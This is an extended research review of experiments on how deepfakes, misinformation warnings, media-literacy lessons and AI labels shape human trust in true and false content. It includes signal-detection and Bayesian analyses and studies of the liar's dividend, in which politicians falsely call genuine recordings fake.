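Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, found that people who had seen mostly false headlines were more likely to take a true one for false. Orchinik randomly assigned participants to a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines, and they made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. Those who had seen mostly true headlines were more likely to believe a false one. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*,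 a later paper on the same idea, reports this pattern in a large survey experiment and in a repeat in which participants had a financial incentive.

People made these mistakes quickly. They should have taken longer if they had carefully weighed each headline and then decided to be strict. Orchinik's modelling suggests that they instead learned how much of the feed to expect to be true, and that this expectation shaped their first reaction. If so, Levine's default of believing others would be partly a habit that people pick up in mostly honest surroundings and could lose in dishonest ones.

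Experiments on deepfake video also give conflicting results. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, asked people whether short clips of faces were real or fake. Participants caught 73% of the fakes when half of the clips were fake, but only 55% when a fifth were. Their ability to tell real from fake did not change significantly, but when fakes were rarer, they needed clearer signs of tampering before calling a clip fake. In Groh and colleagues' experiment on political speeches, by contrast, people who saw mostly fakes answered "fake" slightly less often.

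| | What people judged | Share false or fake | Effect of a higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and colleagues | News headlines | 17% to 83% | Less trust in news, no change in ratings of headlines |
| Orchinik | News headlines | Mostly true or mostly false | More true headlines mistaken for false |
| Josephs and colleagues | Clips of faces | 20% or 50% | Many more fakes caught, with similar discernment |
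| Groh and colleagues | Political speeches | 20% or 80% | Slightly fewer "fake" answers |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two deepfake experiments. Josephs and colleagues told participants after every clip whether they had been right, so they could learn how common fakes were. Groh and colleagues gave no answers until the end. If so, people become suspicious because of the fakes they find out about, while undetected fakes leave their trust intact. Many undetected fakes could then cause less doubt than a few well-publicised ones. Talk about fakes can also have an effect on its own. Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025) found in *It's All Fake News!* that merely telling people about misinformation in the news made them less inclined to follow the news.

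### How much doubt is warranted

A person who trusts a feed less after it has filled up with fakes may be right to do so. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much doubt is justified.

Suppose that a share q of all items is fake, and that a fake passes a person's inspection with probability m. Suppose too, for now, that real items always pass. The chance that an item which has passed is real is then

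(1 − q) / (1 − q + qm)

If every real item passes, the probability that an item that has passed is real equals the share of items that are real divided by the share that pass, whether real or fake. If 5% of 1,000 items are fake and half of the fakes pass, 950 real items and 25 fakes get through, so an item that has passed is 97% likely to be real. If half of the 1,000 items are fake and 90% of the fakes pass, 500 real items and 450 fakes get through, and the probability falls to 53%.

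| Share of items that are fake (q) | 10% of fakes pass | 50% of fakes pass | 90% of fakes pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 66.7% | 52.6% |

When fakes are rare, their quality has little effect on how much people should trust what they see. If 5% of items are fake, going from fakes that almost everyone spots to fakes that almost nobody spots lowers the probability that a real-looking item is real by only four percentage points. Even if every fake passed as real, 95% of the items would still be real. Learning that deepfakes have become common would therefore be a better reason to doubt most of what one sees than learning that they have become undetectable.

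The right value of q depends on where an item comes from. It may be well under 1% for a newspaper with a reputation to protect, and very high for anonymous accounts posting combat footage on the first day of a war. The estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI text should not be used as q, since much of that text is not false. If people apply one level of suspicion to everything, they will doubt the newspaper too much and believe the anonymous accounts too much.

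In an experiment by Josephs and colleagues with equal numbers of real and fake clips, participants called 28% of the real ones fake. Suppose the same people judged 1,000 clips, 5% of them fake, with the same error rates. They would catch about 37 of the 50 fakes and wrongly reject about 267 of the 950 real clips. Of the clips they rejected, 88% would be real. Of those they accepted, 98% would be real, so nearly all of their mistakes would come from doubting real clips.

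In practice people do adjust, as the condition with only 20% fakes showed. Signal detection theory also gives the cut-off that would produce the most correct answers, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad:

c = ln((1 − q)/q) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the d′ of 1.29 that Josephs and colleagues measured, the best value of c is 0 when half of the clips are fake and about 1.07 when a fifth are. A hit rate of 55% with the same d′ implies that participants' actual c was about 0.52. They had moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, and were still too ready to call real clips fake. A viewer who thought that missing a fake was much worse than rejecting a real clip could defend that choice.

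Justified caution and indiscriminate disbelief can therefore look identical in a single set of answers, because in both cases people reject more of everything and get no better at telling real from fake. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check whether the extra doubt matches how common fakes are, and whether people drop it when they move to a more reliable source.

By that standard, most of the doubt about individual items in these experiments is justified. Participants in Orchinik's mostly false feed were right to expect the next headline to be false, even though they disbelieved some true ones as a result. But their expectations carried over into new settings, where the doubt could become excessive. Someone who spends an hour reading fabricated stories and then opens a reliable news site may reject good reporting out of habit. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*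 describes this persistence as partial, so the habit may fade as people get used to the new setting.

Participants in the study by Altay and colleagues made a different mistake. A reader who notices that most headlines in a set are false should be more doubtful about the next one, but their ratings stayed the same. Instead, they lost trust in the news, although headlines chosen by researchers were almost no evidence about the news outside the experiment. They still accepted true headlines as readily as before, so their disbelief was not indiscriminate.

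The experiments therefore give more support to the fear that general trust will decline than to the fear that people will stop believing true reports when they read them. Their main weakness is that they cover minutes or hours, whereas people meet synthetic content over years.

Records of what people do online cover a longer period, although they cannot prove cause and effect. *Misinformation in action* used repeated surveys and browsing data from Americans, and linked exposure to fake news with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both parties. People who already distrusted the media may have sought out such sites. Among moderates and conservatives, exposure was also linked to higher confidence in political institutions, at a time when conservatives were in power. Most of the fake news they had visited leaned to the right. If fakes had made these readers doubt everything,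 their confidence in government should have fallen too.

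## What warnings, lessons and AI labels do to belief

Many people have heard about deepfakes without ever knowingly watching one. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports that five popular American news sites had 11,700 articles mentioning deepfakes in March 2021, and that 62.5% of those articles used words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". Only 4.1% of the British adults in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment had already seen the well-known deepfake of Obama.

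Knowing about deepfakes can lead people to mistake real videos for fakes. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping. According to Ternovski and colleagues, forensic experts found no evidence that the video had been manipulated, and the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye".

### How a warning can lead people to reject true content

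A warning is one of Levine's triggers for suspicion. Signal detection theory suggests that a warning could lead people to expect more fakes, so they would need less evidence to call something fake and would reject more real and fake content alike. They would get better at telling the two apart only if the warning also taught them a usable sign of fakery.

Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.1 judges 1,000 items, 100 of them fake. To make as few mistakes as possible, they set their cut-off to suit the share of fakes they expect. The table shows what happens if a warning raises that expected share from the correct 10% to 30%.

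| | Expected share of fakes | d′ | Fakes caught (of 100) | Real items rejected (of 900) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10% | 1.1 | 7 | 5 | 98 |
| After a warning alone | 30% | 1.1 | 41 | 84 | 143 |
| After a warning that doubles d′ | 30% | 2.2 | 76 | 62 | 86 |

The warning alone helps the person catch 34 more fakes but makes them reject 79 more real items. If the warning also teaches them a sign of fakes that doubles their discernment, they make fewer mistakes than before the warning. They still reject 62 real items, mainly because they expect three times as many fakes as there are.

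A warning could easily make people expect too many fakes. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, cite estimates from 2022 that disinformation makes up between 1% and 6% of what the average person in the United States and Europe reads and watches. The share may have risen since.

### What general warnings do

Ternovski and colleagues ran two experiments on American voters in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor, posing as a politician, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half saw the real recording and the rest saw a face-swapped deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning, directly above the clip, that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

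Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was fake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, but a warning that helped people tell fake from real would have raised the rating more for the deepfake.

The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". All 1,925 participants knew Romney's party, so the promise could have struck them as odd. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. The warning also reduced, by 14 percentage points, the share who said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

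These are large effects for a two-sentence warning, but its position may explain part of them. The warning appeared above the clip, so participants may have taken it as a hint about that clip. Ternovski and colleagues also chose statements that sounded unlikely, and they acknowledge that in ordinary life much more time may pass between seeing a news story about deepfakes and seeing a politician's video.

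In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) separated the warning from the items people judged. In November 2023, they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch one of two explainer videos, each about two minutes long, or no video. One video showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The other used the same tools to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. Neither video gave advice on spotting fakes.

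Participants then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had ever happened. Those who had watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item false than those who had watched nothing. Participants called about half of all items false, so this is an increase of just under four percentage points. The increase applied to both genuine and false news. The art video had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two videos was not significant either.

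The study's title, which states that information about generative AI "decreases believability of news", overstates the evidence for this shift. When Tulin and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each participant, neither differed significantly between the groups. The significant result came from a separate analysis that treated each person's eight answers as independent, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. Discernment was close to zero in every group, so the items may have been too hard for any improvement to show. In written comments, however, most people who had watched the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

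A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that warnings can make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants outside the control group saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

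News coverage of misinformation lowered ratings of true claims by about 0.13 points in both the United States and Poland. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Seeing such coverage once therefore seems to do little lasting damage, but people who follow the news may see it again every few days.

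Fact-checks did better, and in the United States they were the only posts that improved discernment. Those that named the politician or outlet behind a false claim lowered belief in false claims there by 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and in true claims by 0.11. But if only one in twenty of the claims people read is false, the total loss of belief in true claims is almost six times the loss in false ones. The practical harm may still be small, because a drop of 0.11 points will seldom turn belief into disbelief.

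Hoes and colleagues also tested, in effect, whether warnings work by making people think that falsehoods are common. One version of the news coverage told readers that misinformation is not widespread. If warnings work that way, this version should have caused less doubt than the standard one, but it caused about as much in both countries. More than a third of participants failed a check on what their posts had emphasised, but the results were similar among those who passed.

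Merely mentioning misinformation may therefore make people suspicious, however common they think it is. That would fit Levine's idea of a trigger better than the table's calculation, in which doubt depends on the share of fakes people expect. Hoes and colleagues suggest that giving readers an actual figure might have reassured them more.

Warnings may also lower trust in journalism without changing how people judge particular items. In June 2023, Dobber and colleagues gave 658 Dutch adults a news article about generative AI or, for comparison, one about older workers. People who read an alarmist article or one about what society could lose to AI trusted journalism less than the comparison group, by 0.44 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but they were no less certain whether four captioned news pictures were real. Neutral and reassuring articles had no significant effect on trust. However,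 the five AI articles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that calmer coverage does less damage to trust.

### Lessons that teach people what to look for

A warning that fakes exist doesn't help people find them. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested short lessons that describe the flaws in AI images, including merged fingers, unnaturally smooth skin, unreadable lettering and impossible shadows. Some participants read tips, some saw the same tips with example pictures, and others played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on each flaw. All then judged 15 new images, ten of which were AI-made, and the researchers compared them with people who had received no lesson.

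The main experiment had usable data from 1,112 participants, and a repeat had usable data from 561. The table gives the average scores. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from those averages.

| | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | d′ | Fakes caught (repeat) | Real images accepted (repeat) | d′ (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | 68% | 83% | 1.45 |
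| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | 80% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Illustrated tips | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | 81% | 83% | 1.84 |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 1.30 | 78% | 75% | 1.43 |

Illustrated tips worked best. In both experiments, they raised the share of fakes people caught by 13 percentage points. They also raised d′, a measure of how well people tell fake images from real ones, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the gain. In the repeat experiment, people who played the game caught nine percentage points more of the fakes than people who had received no lesson, but they accepted eight points fewer of the real images and their d′ did not improve.

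Geissler and colleagues conclude that, apart from the game in the repeat experiment, the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. Their evidence is inconclusive. They tried to show that any change in accuracy on real images was smaller than five percentage points, but could not do so for any of the lessons. For illustrated tips in the main experiment, the results were compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

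The distinction matters most where fakes are rare. Suppose the four-point drop after illustrated tips in the main experiment was real, and 5% of 1,000 images are fake. The tips would then help people catch six or seven more fakes but lead them to reject 38 more real pictures. In the repeat experiment there was almost no drop, and the same calculation gives about six more fakes caught and two more real pictures rejected. The tips are probably useful, but how useful depends on how many real pictures they lead people to reject, which neither experiment measured precisely.

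The researchers also tried two lessons without tips. One explained in simple language how AI learns to generate images, and the other gave people ten practice images with immediate feedback. Neither led to a reliable improvement in catching fakes. People evidently don't learn where to look in an image from knowing how a generator works.

Two weeks later, the benefits of the tips were no longer statistically significant in the main experiment. In the repeat experiment, people who had seen illustrated tips still caught 78% of fakes, compared with 69% for people who had received no lesson. As image generators improve, someone who has learned to look for merged fingers may become more confident in a fake with perfect hands. Geissler and colleagues raise a similar concern that people who apply image tips to video or audio may miss fakes or doubt genuine recordings.

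### The dispute over inoculation

Psychologists have studied a broader kind of lesson called inoculation, or prebunking. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weak example of manipulation, along with a warning and a refutation. Some versions are short videos about techniques such as emotional language and conspiracy thinking. Others are games such as *Bad News*, in which the player plays someone spreading misinformation.

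Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how these game-based lessons came into dispute. Early reports emphasised that players identified more misinformation. In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the data with signal detection theory. They found that players had become more likely to call any news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

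Supporters of inoculation have since produced a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

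This is the best evidence that a lesson can improve judgement without making people more doubtful overall, and it draws on a far larger sample than the earlier reanalysis. However, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their false items shared obvious signs of manipulation, participants could have learned to recognise those signs without getting better at judging news elsewhere. Repeating similar experiments would not remove that weakness. Stafford has no evidence that the items had this flaw, and was still more inclined to believe in inoculation after reading the new analysis.

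The study by Hoes and colleagues, which Stafford also counts as independent support for the critics, supports them only partly. Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not inoculation games or videos, and they compared accuracy ratings instead of calculating d′ and c. Their American fact-checks improved discernment, which does not fit the claim that such measures only produce scepticism.

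Another review of the field was more cautious. In slides from June 2025, Pfänder and Altay described their project to collect raw data from many misinformation experiments and calculate the changes in discernment and bias. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether the interventions helped people tell true from false or only made them more sceptical.

### Why some lessons help and others only add doubt

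The proportion of false items in the tests cannot explain the results here. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association (APA), notes that extra scepticism can appear when a test contains more false items than true ones. However, Tulin and colleagues reported added doubt with equal numbers of each, and Hoes and colleagues reported it with more true claims than false ones. Geissler's team used twice as many fakes as real images and found little sign of added doubt.

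The results fit better with what people learned from each intervention. The warning above Ternovski's clips, the video about disinformation and the news coverage in Hoes's experiment gave people a reason to worry but no guidance on what to look for. Illustrated tips and inoculation gave them specific signs to check. In Hoes's study, even the standard tips for spotting fake news did not significantly increase doubt about true claims in the United States or Poland, though they did not significantly improve discernment either.

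But Geissler's team told everyone, including the people who received no lesson, that some of the images would be AI-made. The experiment therefore measured only what the tips added to that mild warning. Someone who reads the same tips in a newspaper gets the warning and the tips together, so their doubt could rise more than it did in the experiment.

A sign is also useful only if fakes have it and real items mostly lack it. The tips about merged fingers worked on images that contained such errors. Emotional language is a less reliable sign because reputable news outlets use it too. The APA statement reports that some prebunking lessons slightly lower trust in ambiguous real news, and suggests that this may be healthy if the headline is sensational. Doubting a headline's tone is reasonable, but the event it describes may still have happened.

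Lessons that closely match the test may look more effective than they would be in daily life. Dobber and colleagues describe a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, in which inoculation improved credibility discernment by 0.20 standard deviations and did not make accurate information seem less credible. Researchers in those experiments mostly warned people about one falsehood and then tested them on accurate claims about the same topic. A general lesson about AI has to work on topics the teacher could not foresee.

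It may also help to include genuine items in the lesson. Geissler and colleagues discuss an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people trained repeatedly on the flaws in synthetic faces and then tended to call any face synthetic. Chen's team suspected this was because the training included no real faces. Seeing only fakes teaches people what flaws look like, but not how often ordinary photographs have odd lighting or an awkward hand.

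Feedback can correct the same problem, according to the APA statement. In experiments with inoculation games, players who practised with feedback became better at telling true from false mainly because they recognised more of the real news. Ten rounds of feedback without any tips did not help Geissler's participants, so feedback may work only when people already have a rule to refine.

### What AI labels do to the items that carry them

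An AI label marks a particular item as made wholly or partly by AI. Unlike a general warning, it doesn't necessarily make people suspicious of everything else. It describes how the item was made, but many readers will take it as a judgement about whether the item is true.

In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers rate the article as less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or make them more concerned about online misinformation in general. The label's effects were therefore much narrower than the indiscriminate disbelief that some people fear.

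The label lowers belief even when the article is accurate. About a quarter of pages on the open web contain AI text, and much of it is harmless, so labeling every such page would make a lot of correct information less credible. Readers may be reasonable to trust AI-written articles less, since they may have found chatbots unreliable before. But a label that covers everything from light editing to complete fabrication does little to help them decide how much less to trust an article. In the same experiment, drawing more attention to the use of AI made the loss of perceived accuracy smaller, so readers may react less harshly when they know more about what the AI did.

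A 2026 study in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that AI labels on posts about science lowered belief in true posts and raised belief in false ones. That is worse than the effect of a general warning, which usually helps people reject some falsehoods. The label may have made readers rely less on their own judgement of the content, which would pull their ratings of true and false posts towards the middle. Or some readers may have trusted the false posts more because they associate AI with objectivity, but this would not explain why they trusted the true ones less.

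Labeling a claim "false" would avoid this confusion, but someone has to check the claim first. Even when a label correctly identifies a fake, the fake keeps some of its influence, as the experiments with fabricated confessions showed.

### What AI labels do to everything else

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when they attached warnings to some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. Those warnings were about truth, not AI, but readers used to AI labels could similarly assume that anything without one is authentic.

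They would be partly right, because removing labelled AI items from a set raises the share of authentic ones. But people who want to deceive have the least reason to disclose that they used AI. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, of which 800 are made without AI, 180 are harmless AI posts and 20 are deceptive AI posts. Labels appear on 150 of the harmless AI posts but on only two of the deceptive ones.

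Of the 848 posts without a label, only 48 (5.7%) come from AI, compared with 20% of the whole feed. But 18 of them (2.1%) are deceptive, compared with 2.0% before labelling. A reader who trusts the unlabelled posts more because fewer of them come from AI is wrong to think that they are less likely to deceive.

In this example, labels would have to cover at least four of the 20 deceptive posts before unlabelled posts became any safer. In general, labels have to cover a larger share of deceptive posts than of all posts. Disclosure by honest users cannot achieve that, so platforms would need a way to find undisclosed fakes. Geissler and colleagues report that automated detectors are often inaccurate and that many deepfake images have neither a watermark nor enough embedded data to identify them.

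## The liar's dividend: false claims that real evidence is fake

Chesney and Citron described the liar's dividend, which a person caught on a genuine recording may gain just by making other people unsure whether the recording is real. The person does not have to prove that it is fake.

Public figures were falsely calling evidence fake before most people had access to AI tools. As Schiff, Schiff and Bueno recount in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

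### Two ways a false denial can pay

Schiff and colleagues distinguish two strategies. The first is to spread uncertainty about what is real. Dastis told viewers that some of the photos dated back to 2012 and that everyone should be patient. Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Such claims give voters who only want to know the truth a reason to be less sure that the scandal is real, so they may judge the politician less harshly. This strategy should work best on people with no strong loyalty to either side.

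The second strategy is to rally supporters against an accuser. Fouts said his opponents had released the tapes to disrupt an event on Martin Luther King Day. A politician's supporters want a reason to keep liking him, and a story about dishonest enemies gives them one. Even those who privately think the tape is real may still say they support him, because they don't want the other side to win.

Only the first strategy clearly depends on synthetic content. "Anyone could have faked this" becomes a better excuse as fakes get cheaper and more convincing, whereas politicians could accuse their enemies of lying long before computers existed. If false denials worked only by rallying supporters, better AI might have little effect on how well they work.

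### Denying a written report

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the researchers compared people who saw no response from the politician with people who read a statement dismissing the story as false. One version of the statement emphasised how much misleading information was circulating, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote both versions and told participants so at the end.

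Participants then used five-point scales to indicate whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. They also said whether they believed the story and whether they trusted the media.

Both strategies worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician when he or she did not respond, compared with 32 to 34% when the politician claimed the story was false. In a repeat of the experiment in November 2022, opposition fell from 58% to about 49%. Across the four experiments, the uncertainty strategy raised average support by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying strategy by 0.21.

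These effects are small to medium. A fall of ten percentage points in opposition sounds larger, partly because it counts everyone who moved from "disagree" to the neutral middle of the scale. In the first experiment, the largest change on any single question was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers removed most signs of which news outlet had reported the scandal, and a politician might find it harder to dismiss a report from a newspaper that voters know and trust.

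The strategies did not divide the public as the researchers had expected. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Independents responded no more to the uncertainty strategy than the politician's own side did. When asked whether they would support the politician, supporters of the other party typically moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", so they were less hostile but few were likely to vote for the politician.

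The denials' effect on belief in the scandal is less clear. Three of the experiments found no significant effect, but their question was ambiguous because "the story" could have meant either the scandal or the politician's account of it. The final experiment asked instead whether the politician had "really said" the words in the report. Of those who saw no response, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the uncertainty statement and 35% after the rallying statement. So the denials probably change some minds about the facts, but they may also help in other ways, for instance by making the politician look like a fighter.

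Another experiment in the series tested whether calling a story misinformation works better than older responses to a scandal. Some participants read the uncertainty statement, some read a flat denial that did not mention misinformation, and the rest read an apology. The uncertainty statement produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. Support after the flat denial was not significantly higher than after the apology or significantly lower than after the uncertainty statement.

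This result doesn't show how much of the dividend is new. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a politician who blames misinformation today may gain no more than one who flatly denied a story would have gained decades ago. Alternatively, flat denials may work better now because listeners think of fake news even when the politician doesn't mention it. Deciding between these explanations would require a similar experiment from before the public had heard of fake news or deepfakes.

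The denials did not reduce general trust in the media compared with no response. Only 23 to 33% of the participants who saw no response trusted the media, so trust may have had little room to fall. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty statement than after the apology, and 0.09 lower after the flat denial. An apology confirms that journalists got the story right, so the difference may come from apologies raising trust rather than lies lowering it. Each participant read only one or two such statements, and hearing politicians dismiss true stories every week for years could have a different effect.

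### Denying a genuine video

Deepfakes inspired the idea of the liar's dividend, but Schiff and colleagues found the least evidence for it with video. In two of their experiments, some participants watched a video of the scandal, followed by a statement that the video was a deepfake. Each experiment tested two strategies, and support did not rise significantly in three of the four tests. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

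The exception has several possible explanations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, which may have made the excuse more plausible. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different company to recruit participants.

People's faith in their own eyes doesn't fully explain the contrast between text and video. A politician only had to say that a written report was untrue, but had to claim that someone had deliberately fabricated a video. That bolder claim may have been harder to believe for that reason alone.

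A later experiment found a large dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested 182 people in Germany in early 2024, mostly students, with an average age of 30. Each watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, slurring their words during a speech. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then showed them an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

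The table shows the average ratings on two scales from 1 to 7. On the second, 1 meant the video was not manipulated, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant it was manipulated.

| | Leadership ability | Belief that the video was manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Texas politician, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Texas politician, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Connecticut politician, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Connecticut politician, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

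The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points on average, or about one standard deviation. It also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated, although for the Connecticut politician it only brought them close to "undecided". Trust in the media did not differ significantly between those who read the claim and those who read the apology. People who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but they may have distrusted the media already.

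### Why the two results differ

The two studies' seemingly contradictory results come from different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology.

| | Evidence | Compared with | Gain from the false claim, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Written report | No response | 0.17 to 0.21 in support |
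| Schiff and colleagues | Written report | Apology | 0.10 in support |
| Schiff and colleagues | Video | No response | 0.14 in support in one test, no significant gain in three |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Video | Apology | About 1 in leadership ratings |

An apology confirms that the politician did it, so the gap that Grohmann and colleagues measured combines any gain from lying with any loss from confessing. Leadership ratings averaged about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. If a politician who stayed silent would also have scored 3.0, the whole gap was a reward for lying. The closer that score would have been to 4.2, the more of the gap was a penalty for apologising. It would probably have fallen somewhere in between, since viewers had seen the slurred speech and read the allegation. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that a condition with no response would be a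 useful addition.

The choice of comparison cannot explain the whole difference between the studies, because Schiff and colleagues also tested a false claim against an apology and found an advantage of only 0.10 standard deviations. However, that test used written reports of offensive remarks. Apologising for an insult may make a politician look decent, whereas apologising for being drunk at work amounts to admitting unreliability, and reliability was one of the qualities the German participants rated. Schiff and colleagues instead asked about support, including whether participants would vote for the politician or give money, and people may be slower to change their support.

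The content of the recording may also matter. Viewers of the American clips heard the politician say the offensive words, whereas participants in the German experiment heard slurred speech and had to infer the cause. Alcohol, illness, tiredness or a small edit to the recording could all explain slurred speech, so the politician had more possible excuses. Even after the Texas politician had apologised, participants were on average undecided about whether the video was manipulated. They might have doubted a clear recording of a racist remark much less.

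Participants in the two studies also differed in how well they knew the clips. Grohmann and colleagues note that half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and that people tend to find familiar information more credible. The researchers chose American politicians for their German participants partly to avoid this effect, since someone who remembers a clip from the evening news is unlikely to accept that it is a deepfake. But the German participants could not vote for these politicians and had no reason to care about them, so they may have been easier to sway than real constituents.

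Timing may also explain some of the gap. The German experiment took place more than a year after the last American one, and AI tools had spread widely in between. If the excuse that real evidence is fake has become more believable since 2022, the American results understate today's dividend for video. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that nobody can tell how much the later date matters.

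Grohmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect came from persuading people that the video was fake. Reading the deepfake claim raised belief in manipulation by 0.94 points, and each extra point of belief was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points, or one sixth of the total effect of 1.22 points. The rest came from something else, and the harm done by the apology is an obvious possibility.

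That estimate is rough. The researchers measured belief in manipulation with a single question, and imprecise measurement tends to understate the share. Participants who had a higher opinion of the politician may also have become more willing to call the video fake, which would make the share too large. Still, a politician evidently does not have to convince many people that a video is a deepfake to do much better than one who confesses.

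### A leaked recording in Sudan

Participants in experiments mostly know little about the case beyond the evidence and the denial they are shown, whereas people who hear a real denial know the politician's record and can read what everyone else thinks. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, which analysed reactions to the fake recording of General al-Burhan, also looked at a false claim that a genuine recording was AI-generated.

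In July 2023 a recording circulated in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men made embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a joint statement with one of the men calling the recording an AI fabrication. They used both strategies, pointing out that AI had advanced and that samples of their voices were publicly available, and blaming rivals for making the recording. Later investigations found that it was authentic.

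Commenters ridiculed the claim. Of 105 popular comments on the post, 96 (91.4%) expressed distrust, three were uncertain and two accepted it. The most common reason (35% of those recorded) was that AI could not have produced such a recording. One commenter noted that a satellite navigation system could be heard in the background and that voices overlapped in ways AI could not yet manage. Others called on Ardol to take responsibility for his words or brought up his reputation. Some argued that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice.

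The fake al-Burhan recording drew slightly less distrust, at 82.1% of 106 comments. Few commenters mentioned AI, so that figure doesn't measure how many people spotted the fake. The most common reason for distrust was suspicion of the man who had posted the recording. Another 16% of the reasons came from commenters who seemed to believe the recording was real but rejected what the post said about it. One argued that the army was right to use the buildings in question. The study still counts such comments as distrusting.

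Comments like these are good evidence of the arguments people use in public, but poor evidence of how many people believe something. The researcher selected the most-liked comments on X and excluded those with profanity, so the sample favours popular opinions and may leave out some of the angriest comments. People who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than those who only read them. Nobody asked the commenters whether they believed the recording, so the researcher had to infer it from what they wrote.

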